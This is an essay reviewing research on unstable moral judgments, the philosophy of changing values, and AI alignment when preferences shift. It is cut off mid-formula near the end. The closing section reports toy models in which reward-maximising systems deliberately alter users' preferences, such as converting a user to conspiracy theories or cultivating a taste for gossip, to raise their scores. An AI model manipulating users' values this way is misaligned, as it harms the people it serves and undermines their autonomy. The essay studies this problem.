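When people are asked again after a few weeks to see whether a new opinion has lasted, a different answer may mean only that they were never sure. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judge the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 49% of the ratings on a seven-point scale changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint.

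A system trained on a person's moral judgments can tolerate random variation if it has enough answers. Similarly, Wu's reward models kept most of their accuracy when he flipped a modest share of labels at random. A real change in values is harder to handle, because pooling answers from before and after the change may produce a view the person never held.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish changed values from noise by collecting many judgments from the same people. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should have priority for the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, child dependents, time on the waiting list, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about two days apart. The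 results are based on the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five sessions, which took a little over eight days on average.

Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each patient.

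For each repeated comparison, the researchers identified the patient each person chose more often, then calculated how often that person chose the other one. On average, the less frequent choice made up 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the comparison. This is more inconsistency than it may seem, because the less frequent choice can never exceed 50%. Someone who decided every answer by coin toss would average about 34% over six answers and 38% over ten.

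This measure ignores the order of the answers. Suppose Ruth answers the same question eight times, choosing A four times and then B four times, while her neighbour alternates between A and B. Both score 50%, although Ruth has probably changed her mind and her neighbour probably never had a settled view. Kiley and Vaisey's test of survey answers relies on this difference in order.

The kidney study allows a simpler test. If people waver at random, two answers from the same session should differ as often as two from different sessions. If answers differ more often between sessions, something that lasts longer than a session has changed, though it might only be a mood. Keswani and colleagues pool all the answers and do not report this comparison, but other researchers could make it from their published data.

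### Why patterned wavering can still be noise

Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is not just random noise, because it was related to how people made their decisions. People were less consistent when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority, when they seemed to use more features, or when they took longer to decide.

This makes it unlikely that most of them were clicking without reading. An earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It had 52 people judge similar comparisons in up to ten sessions. When nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on average, but when opinion was divided, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time. In the divisive cases, they took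 longer when they departed from their usual choice. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so accidental clicks explain little of the inconsistency.

But none of this shows that anyone's values changed. The Bradley–Terry model assumes fixed values and random choices, and it also predicts that people will change their answers most often when two options score about the same. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days without changing how she decides. Participants in both studies had to pick a patient, so the researchers cannot tell indifference from a change of mind.

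### A separate model for each session

Keswani and colleagues also tested whether the way people decided changed between sessions. They fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. They then compared two sessions by measuring how often the two models' predictions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12, but they do not report how often people's models changed overall.

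As with the Dutch ratings of values, a decline over time suggests that some changes last, so this correlation is the study's best evidence of real change. But the evidence is weak, because time explains only about 1% of the variation in agreement. The analysis also pools all participants, so the correlation could arise because people who put off their next session also answered less carefully.

Disagreement between the models is much weaker evidence of changed values without the link to time. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to separate sessions from a simulated participant who always followed the same rule. Those models agreed with each other only about 88% of the time, because one session doesn't contain enough comparisons to pin the rule down. The models for real people agreed about 80% of the time, so about 12 of the 20 points of disagreement would be expected even from someone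 who never changed. The other eight points could come from wavering rather than changed values, because the simulated participant never wavered. A better baseline would be a simulated participant with fixed weights who wavers as often as real people do.

People may also follow rules that a logistic model represents badly. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Several ignored small differences between patients, and some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. If a model gives every year the same weight, its estimate of that weight will depend on which patients appear in a session, even if the person's rule stays the same.

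Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated questions | Models across sessions | People | Pattern in the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied on few features at first, and fewer later |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | Relied on more features at first, but fewer later |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Relied on many features throughout |
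| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | Relied on the most features, with large changes in their weights |

Dividing people at the median puts about half of them on the unstable side however little anyone changed. The strongest result for the last group, a correlation of 0.74 between session number and how far the weights had shifted, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured the shift by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next. That total can only grow, and random error in the weights would make it grow too.

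### Testing early models on later answers

To see how instability affects AI, Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together. With GPT-2, the gap between these two groups was only 5 points, but the error rate was higher in every group than with the individual networks.

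These results show that inconsistent people are hard to predict, whatever the reason. If someone departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts her usual choice will be wrong 20% of the time.

A better test for change is to train a model on one session and test it on later ones. For the group that was unsteady on both measures, errors increased significantly over time when the model had learned from the first, third or fourth session, and fell just short of significance for the second. The regression results in the paper's appendix give an idea of the size of the increase. If the logarithms in them are natural ones, a model trained on the first session would have these error rates:

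| Group | 10 comparisons later | 240 comparisons later |
|---|---|---|
| Steady on both measures | 15% | 17% |
| Unsteady on both measures | 27% | 31% |

The 240 comparisons cover four more sessions, or about a week. In that time, the model's error for the unsteady group rose by about 4 points, but it had started 12 points above the steady group's. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from inconsistency present from the beginning. A week is short, though, and values that drift for years could reduce an old model's accuracy much more.

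Even the rise of 4 points may not reflect a change in values, because people who grow careless also become harder to predict. Training a model on the last session and testing it on earlier ones would help separate these explanations. If people's values had drifted, the model should make more errors the further back it is tested, but if they had grown careless, it should make fewer errors on their early answers, which they gave with more care.

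### Inconsistent ratings in training data

RLHF datasets seldom include the same question twice for the same person, so engineers usually can't check whether a person's answers waver. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found some repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. In 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical items, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

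The researchers classified 44 cases in which exactly the same exchange was repeated. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences people formed on the spot, four to mistakes such as careless reading, and one to a genuine preference that had not yet settled. But their scheme has no category for someone who has changed her mind. They also relied heavily on what the exchange was about, so the totals partly reflect their own view of which exchanges a person could care about.

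Removing inconsistent people from a dataset can change the majority's judgments as well as the amount of noise. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of the explanation may be that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to differ by 15 points, and so counts as consistent. If so, the filter would remove some people because they are lenient.

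### A settled view or a tired one

Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's moral preferences, such as those that come from reflection or more experience with a problem, and ignore "illegitimate" ones, which come from fatigue, lapses of attention or other morally arbitrary causes. The same change in a person's choices can have either kind of cause.

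The two groups whose models came to rely on fewer features illustrate the problem. Someone who starts by weighing eight features and ends up looking mainly at years of life gained may have worked out what matters to her. The researchers cite evidence that people often simplify their decisions this way as they make more choices. She may instead be tired and trying to finish quickly. An AI system should learn from her later choices in the first case and from her earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

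She may also have cared about the same few features all along and become less erratic with practice. Random answers tend to give irrelevant features some weight in a fitted model, so an erratic person can seem to use more features than she does.

The existing data could still narrow down the possibilities. Each session took about 22 minutes, followed by roughly two days of rest. If people simplified because they were tired, they should have done so more towards the end of each session and gone back to weighing more features at the start of the next. If they had settled on a simpler view, they should have applied it from the first comparison of the next session. But boredom with the whole study could also carry over between sessions, so a new experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly assign some people to do the same comparisons in shorter sittings, which would give them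 as much practice with less fatigue.

Keswani and colleagues asked participants about their decisions only at the end of the study, and only if they had completed all five sessions. These participants described their strategy and how they settled difficult cases, then rated and ranked the influence of each feature. The researchers didn't ask them whether their judgments or their way of deciding had changed, so the study provides no evidence about whether people noticed any change. Because participants ranked the features only once, the study also can't show whether their stated priorities had changed.

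A follow-up could show people two of their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by, and why. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong held a third session to investigate whether their participants had changed their judgments for reasons, for instance after discussing the dilemmas with someone. Training would need to distinguish between replies such as "I misread it", "I don't mind which" and "I no longer think past crimes should count". The choice blindness experiments suggest that such explanations can be wrong, but researchers can test some of them. For example, someone who has stopped counting past crimes should ignore them in new comparisons a few weeks later.

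## Whether present values should bind later ones

If someone's values have really changed and will stay changed, it remains an open question whether the new values should decide what happens to her, particularly if she saw the change coming and tried to guard against it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. His ideals do fade, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

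The Russian foresees the change and presumably notices it when it happens. His case therefore separates the moral problem from the psychological ones. Nobody in the story is mistaken about what he valued or when, but his wife still has to decide whether his earlier or later values should count.

### What a forecast of one's own beliefs requires

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, the reflection principle, for how a forecast of one's later beliefs should affect one's present beliefs. If a person supposes that her confidence in some claim will be *n* tomorrow, then on that supposition her confidence today should also be *n*. It follows that her confidence today should equal the expected value of her confidence tomorrow.

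Suppose Ruth is about to read a study of whether street cameras reduce theft. She thinks there is a 70% chance she will end up 0.9 confident that they do, and a 30% chance she will end up 0.2 confident. Her confidence now should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If she were certain she would end up 0.9 confident, she should already be 0.9 confident, because expecting good evidence to convince her is itself evidence.

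Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Ruth's confidence today is only 0.5, and that she will buy or sell any bet at the price she thinks fair. A bookmaker could exploit her as follows:

- Today he pays her 50p for a ticket that obliges her to pay him £1 if cameras reduce theft.
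- He also sells her, for 49p, a ticket that pays her 70p if she ends up 0.9 confident. She thinks this has a 70% chance, so the price is fair.
- Once she has read the study, she buys back the first ticket at her new price.

If she ends at 0.9, she has received 50p and 70p and paid 49p and 90p. If she ends at 0.2, she has received 50p and paid 49p and 20p. She loses 19p either way, which is the gap between 0.69 and 0.50.

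The principle has exceptions. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tomorrow should not become confident today. Yet a bookmaker who knew about the drug could take money from her by buying a ticket from her today that pays if she can fly, then selling it back tomorrow at a higher price. A guaranteed loss therefore doesn't always show that today's level of confidence is wrong. Forgetting is another exception. A woman who knows that she had eggs this morning also knows that in a year she will have no idea what she ate, but that is no reason to be unsure now.

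Van Fraassen (1995) later generalized the principle, defended it without relying on bets, and replied to critics. Their examples mostly resembled Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disorder his mind. He also held, as *Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains, that someone who states her own probability makes a commitment rather than merely describing herself. On that view, a woman who says she is 90% confident but expects to be 20% confident tomorrow is like someone who makes a promise she expects to break. But this leaves unclear what she should think if she expects the drug. Other philosophers prefer to restrict the principle to people who are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence. That restriction handles the drug and the eggs, but few real people satisfy it.

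### Why forecasts of values are different

If the same rule held for values, the Russian would have to abandon most of his ideals as soon as he predicted losing them. Suppose he now rates the importance of giving the land away at 10 out of 10, and thinks there is an 80% chance that he will rate it at 2 in middle age and a 20% chance that he will still rate it at 10. His expected future rating is 3.6, but nobody would advise him to care only that much today.

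Ruth's belief about cameras concerns a fact that will be the same tomorrow, so a better-informed opinion tomorrow is evidence about it. The Russian's forecast is evidence only of what he will care about. If he predicts that comfort will matter more to him than justice, his prediction is not evidence about whether comfort is more important than justice.

The forecast is more relevant if he would change because he learned something. If he expects to discover that peasants who receive land soon lose it to moneylenders, he has reason to doubt his plan now. However, the discovery would change a belief about peasants and his attitude to the document, while his concern for the peasants would stay the same.

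Learning can also change the value itself. The young man may know peasants and landowners mainly from books, and years of living among them might persuade him that equality matters less than he thought, or more. People who think there are moral facts, and that experience helps us see them, can treat his later view as evidence, much as Ruth treats her later belief. Those who deny that there are moral facts can reach a similar result if he already wants to follow the views he would hold after more experience. In both cases, how much his later view should count now depends on why he would change.

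A forecast from group averages usually leaves that out. Most of the German peace activists, for example, seem to have moved towards conservation as they aged. Ruth could conclude that she will probably do the same, but not that she should value security more today. She could still plan for the change without adopting the new values early. She might avoid signing anything irrevocable about cameras, because she will have to live with it when she feels differently.

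### Letting present values decide

The simplest view is that a person should act on the values she has when she acts. Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, builds this into a method for decisions under risk. The person imagines looking back on her choice from each future it might lead to, but judges the choice by her present values. If the Russian tries this, he will picture himself at forty-five, rich and no longer a socialist, and be appalled, so on this view he should sign the document.

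But at forty-five he has a landowner's values, and the same method then supports revoking it. The rule "present values decide" allows his younger and older selves each to thwart the other. It doesn't help his wife, who has to choose between them, and it wouldn't help an AI system whose designers had written its objective in those words without specifying a date.

Parfit offers her a way to choose. Two parts of a life can be joined by many or few psychological links, which he calls "connections", such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. On what he calls the Complex View of personal identity, being the same person over time consists in these connections and bodily continuity, so it is by nature a matter of degree. He compares it to the survival of a nation. Once historians know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted England's people and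 institutions, there is no further fact about whether the same nation survived. On the rival Simple View, any future person is either wholly me or someone else.

A wife who takes the Complex View may think that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband is only his later self. If so, he cannot release her from it, any more than a stranger could. She needs some such idea because her husband's judgment is clear, and most people think that somebody of sound mind can always waive any promise made to him. People accept that a friend who has promised to withhold cigarettes can keep refusing when the smoker begs, but that is because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment.

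This solution creates a problem for the young man, because Parfit also finds it plausible that a person can bind only his present self. If his ideals have faded by the time the estates arrive, the estates belong to his later self, and the young man has given away someone else's property. Separating the two men more sharply therefore strengthens the young man's claim to his wife's loyalty but weakens his claim to the land. She could say that the separation is only partial, but then her husband is partly the man she made the promise to, and can perhaps partly release her from it.

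Parfit says that the Complex View makes such claims more plausible but doesn't entail them. The idea of a later self also fits a marked change of conviction much better than it fits the changes found in most surveys. The activists' average shift towards conservation was hardly large enough to make them different people.

### Giving weight to every self

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the problem as one of fairness between a person's selves at different times. In ordinary decision theory, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers how likely rain is and how much she would mind getting wet. If how much she minds will change, then under Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution she takes a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves, and chooses the option that scores best on that average.

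Applied to the Russian, with invented scores out of 10, the method works like this:

| Option | Young man's score | Middle-aged man's score | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Keep it | 0 | 8 | 4 |

With equal weights, he should give the land away. If the young man's share of the weight is *w*, giving scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) and keeping scores 8(1 − *w*), so giving scores higher when *w* is more than 0.375. Someone who assigns the middle-aged man three quarters of the weight, perhaps because he will live with the result for longer, would favor keeping the land.

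The arithmetic makes the disagreement precise, but the result depends mostly on the weights. The arithmetic also assumes that the young man's 10 and the older man's 8 measure strength of feeling on one scale, which nobody can check by asking either of them. And the choice may affect who the later self is. If owning estates is what turns him into a cynic, giving them away might make him a contented schoolmaster who rates that decision at 9. With equal weights, giving would then score 9.5. By signing the document, the young man has some influence over which later self's ratings count, and someone who wanted to manipulate him could use the same influence.

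Past selves are harder to include, because they can no longer gain or lose anything in the ordinary sense. Pettigrew argues that it is at least permissible, and sometimes required, to give weight to a past self's values when that self made a sacrifice that benefits the present one. The middle-aged Russian owes his younger self little on this basis, because the young man made no sacrifice for him and tried to give his inheritance away. He would owe more if the young man had spent ten years paying off the estate's debts so that the peasants would receive it free of debt. If he then kept the land, he would be benefiting from work his younger self had done for another purpose.

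### Values a person is trying to acquire

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers people who want their values to change. A student, for example, signs up for a music course because she suspects there is something in classical music she can't yet hear. Her present values don't fully justify the effort, since she would rather listen to something else. Callard argues that the value the student is trying to acquire can justify it, and that she already grasps this value well enough to act on it, though she will understand it properly only if she succeeds.

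This explains why it can be reasonable for a person to give weight to a later view before holding it, but it applies only to values the person is working towards. The Russian is trying to avoid his later values, so his later contentment with his estates, however sincere, is not the kind of justification Callard describes.

Success alone can't be enough either. A man who trains himself to be ruthless in business will probably admire ruthlessness by the time he has managed it. Something other than later approval has to distinguish him from the music student, because both of them approve. The student could have listened carefully for a year and found nothing there, and she would have learned something from that failure. It is less clear what the ruthless man could have discovered that would have given him a reason to stop.

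Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. In the end he had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy about it. He had predicted that his preferences would change and had preferred not to have the new ones, but he approved of them afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit considers whether he chose rightly and asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

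### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

The reluctant father knew what he would become, but L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that affect people in ways they can't know in advance. According to a summary from Oxford University Press (2021), Paul argues that there may be no satisfactory reasons for making such choices, including becoming a parent, at least under common assumptions, some of which are part of standard decision theory. Until someone has a child, she doesn't know what having one will be like for her or how much she will come to care about it.

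Ullmann-Margalit had described a similar difficulty thirty years earlier in *Opting*, an early version of her paper on big decisions. She points out that a rational choice is the one that best satisfies a person's desires given that person's beliefs. But a decision to emigrate or marry may alter so many beliefs and desires at once that the person's later actions have to be judged on a different basis. Ordinarily, a person can work out her new beliefs from her old ones and the new evidence. In these cases she can't, because the way she notices and weighs things changes. The reflection principle doesn't help her, because she has no forecast to average.

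One reply is to use other people's experience as a forecast. *How people make life's biggest decisions*, from the Max Planck Society, recommends observing people who have already faced the choice and taking small, reversible steps before committing fully. This deals with part of Paul's problem. If most reluctant parents end up glad, Ruth can reasonably predict that she would be too. But parenthood has changed those parents' values. As Oxford University Press explains, becoming a parent may make someone value being one enough to outweigh everything she dislikes about it. Ruth would still have to decide whether approval that the choice produces should count in its favour.

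Paul's problem and the Russian's are therefore separate. The Russian knows quite well what he will want in middle age, but that doesn't settle whether to respect it. Better forecasts of people's values, from surveys or from those who know them, would make fewer choices transformative in Paul's sense but would not resolve the Russian's dilemma. McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, raise a more basic doubt about whether people facing such choices have any preferences on which to base a decision. If they don't, neither the present nor the later self has a settled claim, and the person is partly making up her values as she chooses.

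### Drifting

Most changes of values involve no big decision. Ullmann-Margalit says a person drifts when she makes a series of decisions, aware of each but not that any of them is important, and sees only in retrospect that together they shaped her life. She cites a book by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people ending up in careers and marriages without ever making a definite decision. She also cites a study of lawbreakers who never chose a life of crime.

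The Russian could easily lose his ideals this way. He might borrow a little against his expected inheritance, join a club where the other members own land, and put off the transfer for a year because of a bad harvest. None of this would feel like giving up socialism. The document protects him from drifting because he can keep the estates only by asking his wife outright to revoke it, and he can hardly ask without realising how much his values have changed. This is a good argument for the document even if she should sometimes agree.

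This makes the advice to take small steps look less safe. Ullmann-Margalit also recommends small steps where possible. For example, a couple might live together before marrying, or an academic might teach abroad for a term, and then a year, before accepting a permanent post. Each step can be reversed. But after a year abroad, the academic judges the post partly by values she acquired during the trial. She has avoided making the change in a single leap, but she may have drifted into it. Writing down at the start what would count as a reason to go home would help her tell whether she has learned that she likes the new country or has merely got used to it.

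Drifting in this sense still requires decisions, but if Ruth comes to care more about security through twenty years of local news and locking up at night, she may not have decided anything relevant. The theories of choice then don't apply until something like the vote on cameras forces her to act, and by then her present values are the new ones.

### Where the present values came from

The young Russian may also have come to his present ideals gradually, without noticing, perhaps through a tutor who admired socialist writers and friends who took such views for granted. He now wants to protect these ideals from the company of landowners, which would influence him in much the same way. If unnoticed influence counts against his later values, it must also count against his present ones, and present values would then have no special authority.

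This argument succeeds against someone whose only objection to a future change is that it would go unnoticed. It doesn't favour the later values, because they would have unnoticed origins too. If the argument is meant to discredit values with such origins, and not just to show that present and later values are equal in this respect, it discredits too many. Everyone acquired their first values in childhood, without choosing or examining them, so a person who rejected every value with an unnoticed origin would have none left with which to judge the rest. For adults, the premise of unnoticed change is uncertain, because the experimental evidence for it mostly concerns loosely held beliefs.

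One reply is that a value's origin alone does not discredit it. Forgetting who taught us that the earth is round gives us no reason to doubt it, and a man who learned kindness from a grandmother he barely remembers has no less reason to be kind. White's *Aspiration, Disavowal, and (Residual) Practical Identities* gives a related example from a poem whose speaker resolves to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong. She can reject the habit whether she cultivated it to keep the peace or picked it up without noticing. By the same reasoning, she could have examined it and decided to keep it.

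The origin of a value can still matter. If a drug makes someone believe she can fly, the belief is suspect because the drug would have produced it whether or not it was true. A value is similarly suspect if she would have adopted it even with little reason to, for example because someone was paid to instil it. But she can test a belief about flying against the world, whereas she has to test a value against her other values, which have histories of their own. She can test her values this way one at a time, but not all at once.

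According to Pettigrew's review of her essay collection *Normal Rationality*, Ullmann-Margalit held that explaining how a social norm arose can help to justify it, but explaining why it persists cannot. If the same is true of one person's values, the way the person came to hold a value can count in its favour. The Russian's ideals would have a better claim if he reached them by arguing with people who disagreed than if he copied them from his tutor.

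Another reply is that a person can learn how she came to hold a value and endorse it anyway. If she does, it no longer matters that she didn't notice the value forming. Ruth might discover that she prizes independence largely because an overbearing aunt raised her, and conclude that the aunt unintentionally taught her something important.

For this to work, the history has to be true, and people are often wrong about what they used to think and why they changed. The value also helped to form the outlook from which she endorses it. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. One proposed test is whether the person later judges the nudge legitimate. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that someone may do so only because the nudge changed her values. Endorsement is more convincing if the person can also give reasons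 that don't depend on the value, or if she knew the history before the value took hold.

Endorsement also does not rank one set of values above another. The young man can learn where his socialism came from and still endorse it, and the landowner can do the same with his conservatism. Endorsing present values in this way answers the charge that their origins make them worthless, but it does not give them authority over later ones.

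His wife could also consider why his values changed. She could ask him what he knows now that the young man didn't, and whether the young man would have accepted it as a reason to change his mind. If he describes villages where peasants lost their new land to creditors within a year, she might honour the young man's ideals best by agreeing to a different plan for the land. If he says he has grown used to the idea of being rich, he has given her no reason the young man would have accepted. Her husband could fairly object that this makes the young man the judge of what counts as learning, and that a man of forty-five understands some things nobody could have explained to him at twenty-five.

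## What an AI system should serve when preferences change

Unlike the Russian's wife, who can question her husband before she decides which of his values to respect, an AI system's designers usually have to choose in advance, because they train the system to maximise a score that has to come from somebody's evaluations. Most alignment methods assume a single reward function that never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and ask what the system should maximise when a person's evaluations can change and the system can influence that change.

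### A reward function that the system can change

They start with the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. It has a set of possible world states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward.

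Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, to the model. It includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world. The same step can therefore get a different score depending on which θ's reward function is used. If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, designers can use it. Otherwise, they have to decide which reward functions should count, because the model doesn't specify this.

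In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who scores the theories at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores at each step and chooses the highest total. Over three steps, showing him the theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30, so the system converts him.

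The same numbers fit the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when she is tired, but once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right behaviour may be impossible to identify from the mathematics alone, partly because the model leaves out facts that matter, such as whether Bob's new beliefs are true and whether Diana hired the trainer. They doubt that designers could ever list all such facts.

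### Serious news and gossip

A smaller invented example shows how much depends on whose scores count. A system shows a reader either serious news or gossip in each of two periods. She always scores serious news at 5. She scores gossip at 2 at first, but seeing it once changes her, and she then scores it at 8. In a second version, she scores it at 9 after the change.

| Preferences used for scoring | Serious news twice | Gossip twice, first version | Gossip twice, second version |
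|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial ones | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Her final ones | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Those she has at each moment | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |

Serious news wins if the options are judged by her initial preferences, and gossip if they are judged by her final ones. The first version is a tie if they are judged by her preferences at each moment, while one extra point makes gossip win in the second. Showing her one of each never wins.

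That extra point may not mean that she enjoys gossip more, since she may just use the top of the scale more freely. Nobody can check which is true, just as nobody can for the scores of the younger and older Russian. But here, whether the system changes her tastes depends on that single point.

How far ahead the system plans also matters. In the first version, adding a third period breaks the tie, giving gossip 18 points and serious news 15. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar general result for cases with one irreversible change. If the changed person gives higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever would, a system that maximizes the total of the scores she gives at each moment will change her, provided it plans far enough ahead.

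### Eight objectives and how each fails

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluations count:

| Objective | Whose evaluations count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences |
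| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the system | Gives no credit for improving on her natural development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, with no planning beyond the next step | Can still influence her, and makes the system less capable |
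| Privileged reward | Those of one version of her that designers consider correct | Requires designers to pick that version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version she could become, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble real-time reward. RLHF for language models is closer to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Final reward can cause problems even when the system plans for only a single period, in which case gossip earns 8 and serious news earns 5.

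Initial reward, which scores outcomes by the preferences a person starts with, seems safer because the system gains nothing from changing how it is scored. But the system may still have to change the person to score well. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he hasn't pursued it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he hates it once he starts.

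With natural shifts reward, the designers have to predict how the reader would have changed without the system. If her friends would have given her a taste for gossip by the second period, the best plan is serious news followed by gossip, for 5 + 8 = 13. Her natural development may not be good, and the system can still influence her in ways that score well under her natural preferences. The constrained version forbids that influence. It works well for the reader only because serious news happens not to change her. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constraint means the system can only do nothing.

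A myopic system would show serious news to the reader while her tastes were unchanged, because 5 is more than 2. If something else gave her a taste for gossip, the system would keep showing her gossip. Looking only one step ahead can also lead a system to keep choosing clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, looks for a policy that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. It excludes any such policy if another would be better for one version and no worse for the rest. How well this protects the reader depends on what inaction means. Suppose she would otherwise read nothing, which both versions of her score at 0. Gossip scores 4 by her initial preferences and 16 by her changed ones, while serious news scores 10 by both. Each policy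 scores above inaction and neither is better for both versions, so ParetoUD permits both. If she would otherwise read serious news, ParetoUD excludes gossip, because its score of 4 by her initial preferences is below 10.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either can lead to unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a handful of toy examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in a real product. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

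### Asking the reader afterwards

Asking the reader at the end whether she is glad that the system showed her gossip is a weak check, because it amounts to using final reward. She will probably say yes because she now likes gossip, and any influence strong enough to change her tastes is likely to win her approval as well.

The designers could instead ask her what she thought of gossip at the start and judge the system by her answer, but this relies on her memory. If her memory is off by about two thirds of the change, like that of the students in the spanking experiments, she will say she used to score gossip at about 6, when she actually scored it at 2. By these remembered preferences, gossip totals 12 against 10 for serious news, so the designers would approve the change even though they meant to protect her original tastes. Any memory error larger than half the change has this effect.

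People may remember their past tastes in news better than their past beliefs about spanking, but if they remember those tastes as closer to their current ones than they were, the system's influence will look smaller than it was.

### Freezing current values

To avoid relying on memory, the designers could record the reader's preferences at the start and keep serving those. But the record would also preserve her mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers fit its reward model to a user, Charlie, while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the record every so often may not help, because once Bob has come to believe conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them and say in a new survey that he wants them.

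In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which Google DeepMind released in July, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated what might happen if everyone had a personal assistant that drew them towards their past values. Each person's values are represented as a point in a 60-dimensional space. Another point, which drifts and sometimes jumps, represents the values best suited to current conditions. At each step, a person moves part of the way towards the best-suited values and part of the way towards the average of her neighbours' values, with a little random movement. The assistant keeps a running average of her past values, weighted towards recent ones, and pulls her back towards it. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull "alignment strength", although it measures how much the assistant influences the user rather than how well it serves her.

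For one user and a steady drift, they derive how many steps she lags behind the best-suited values:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

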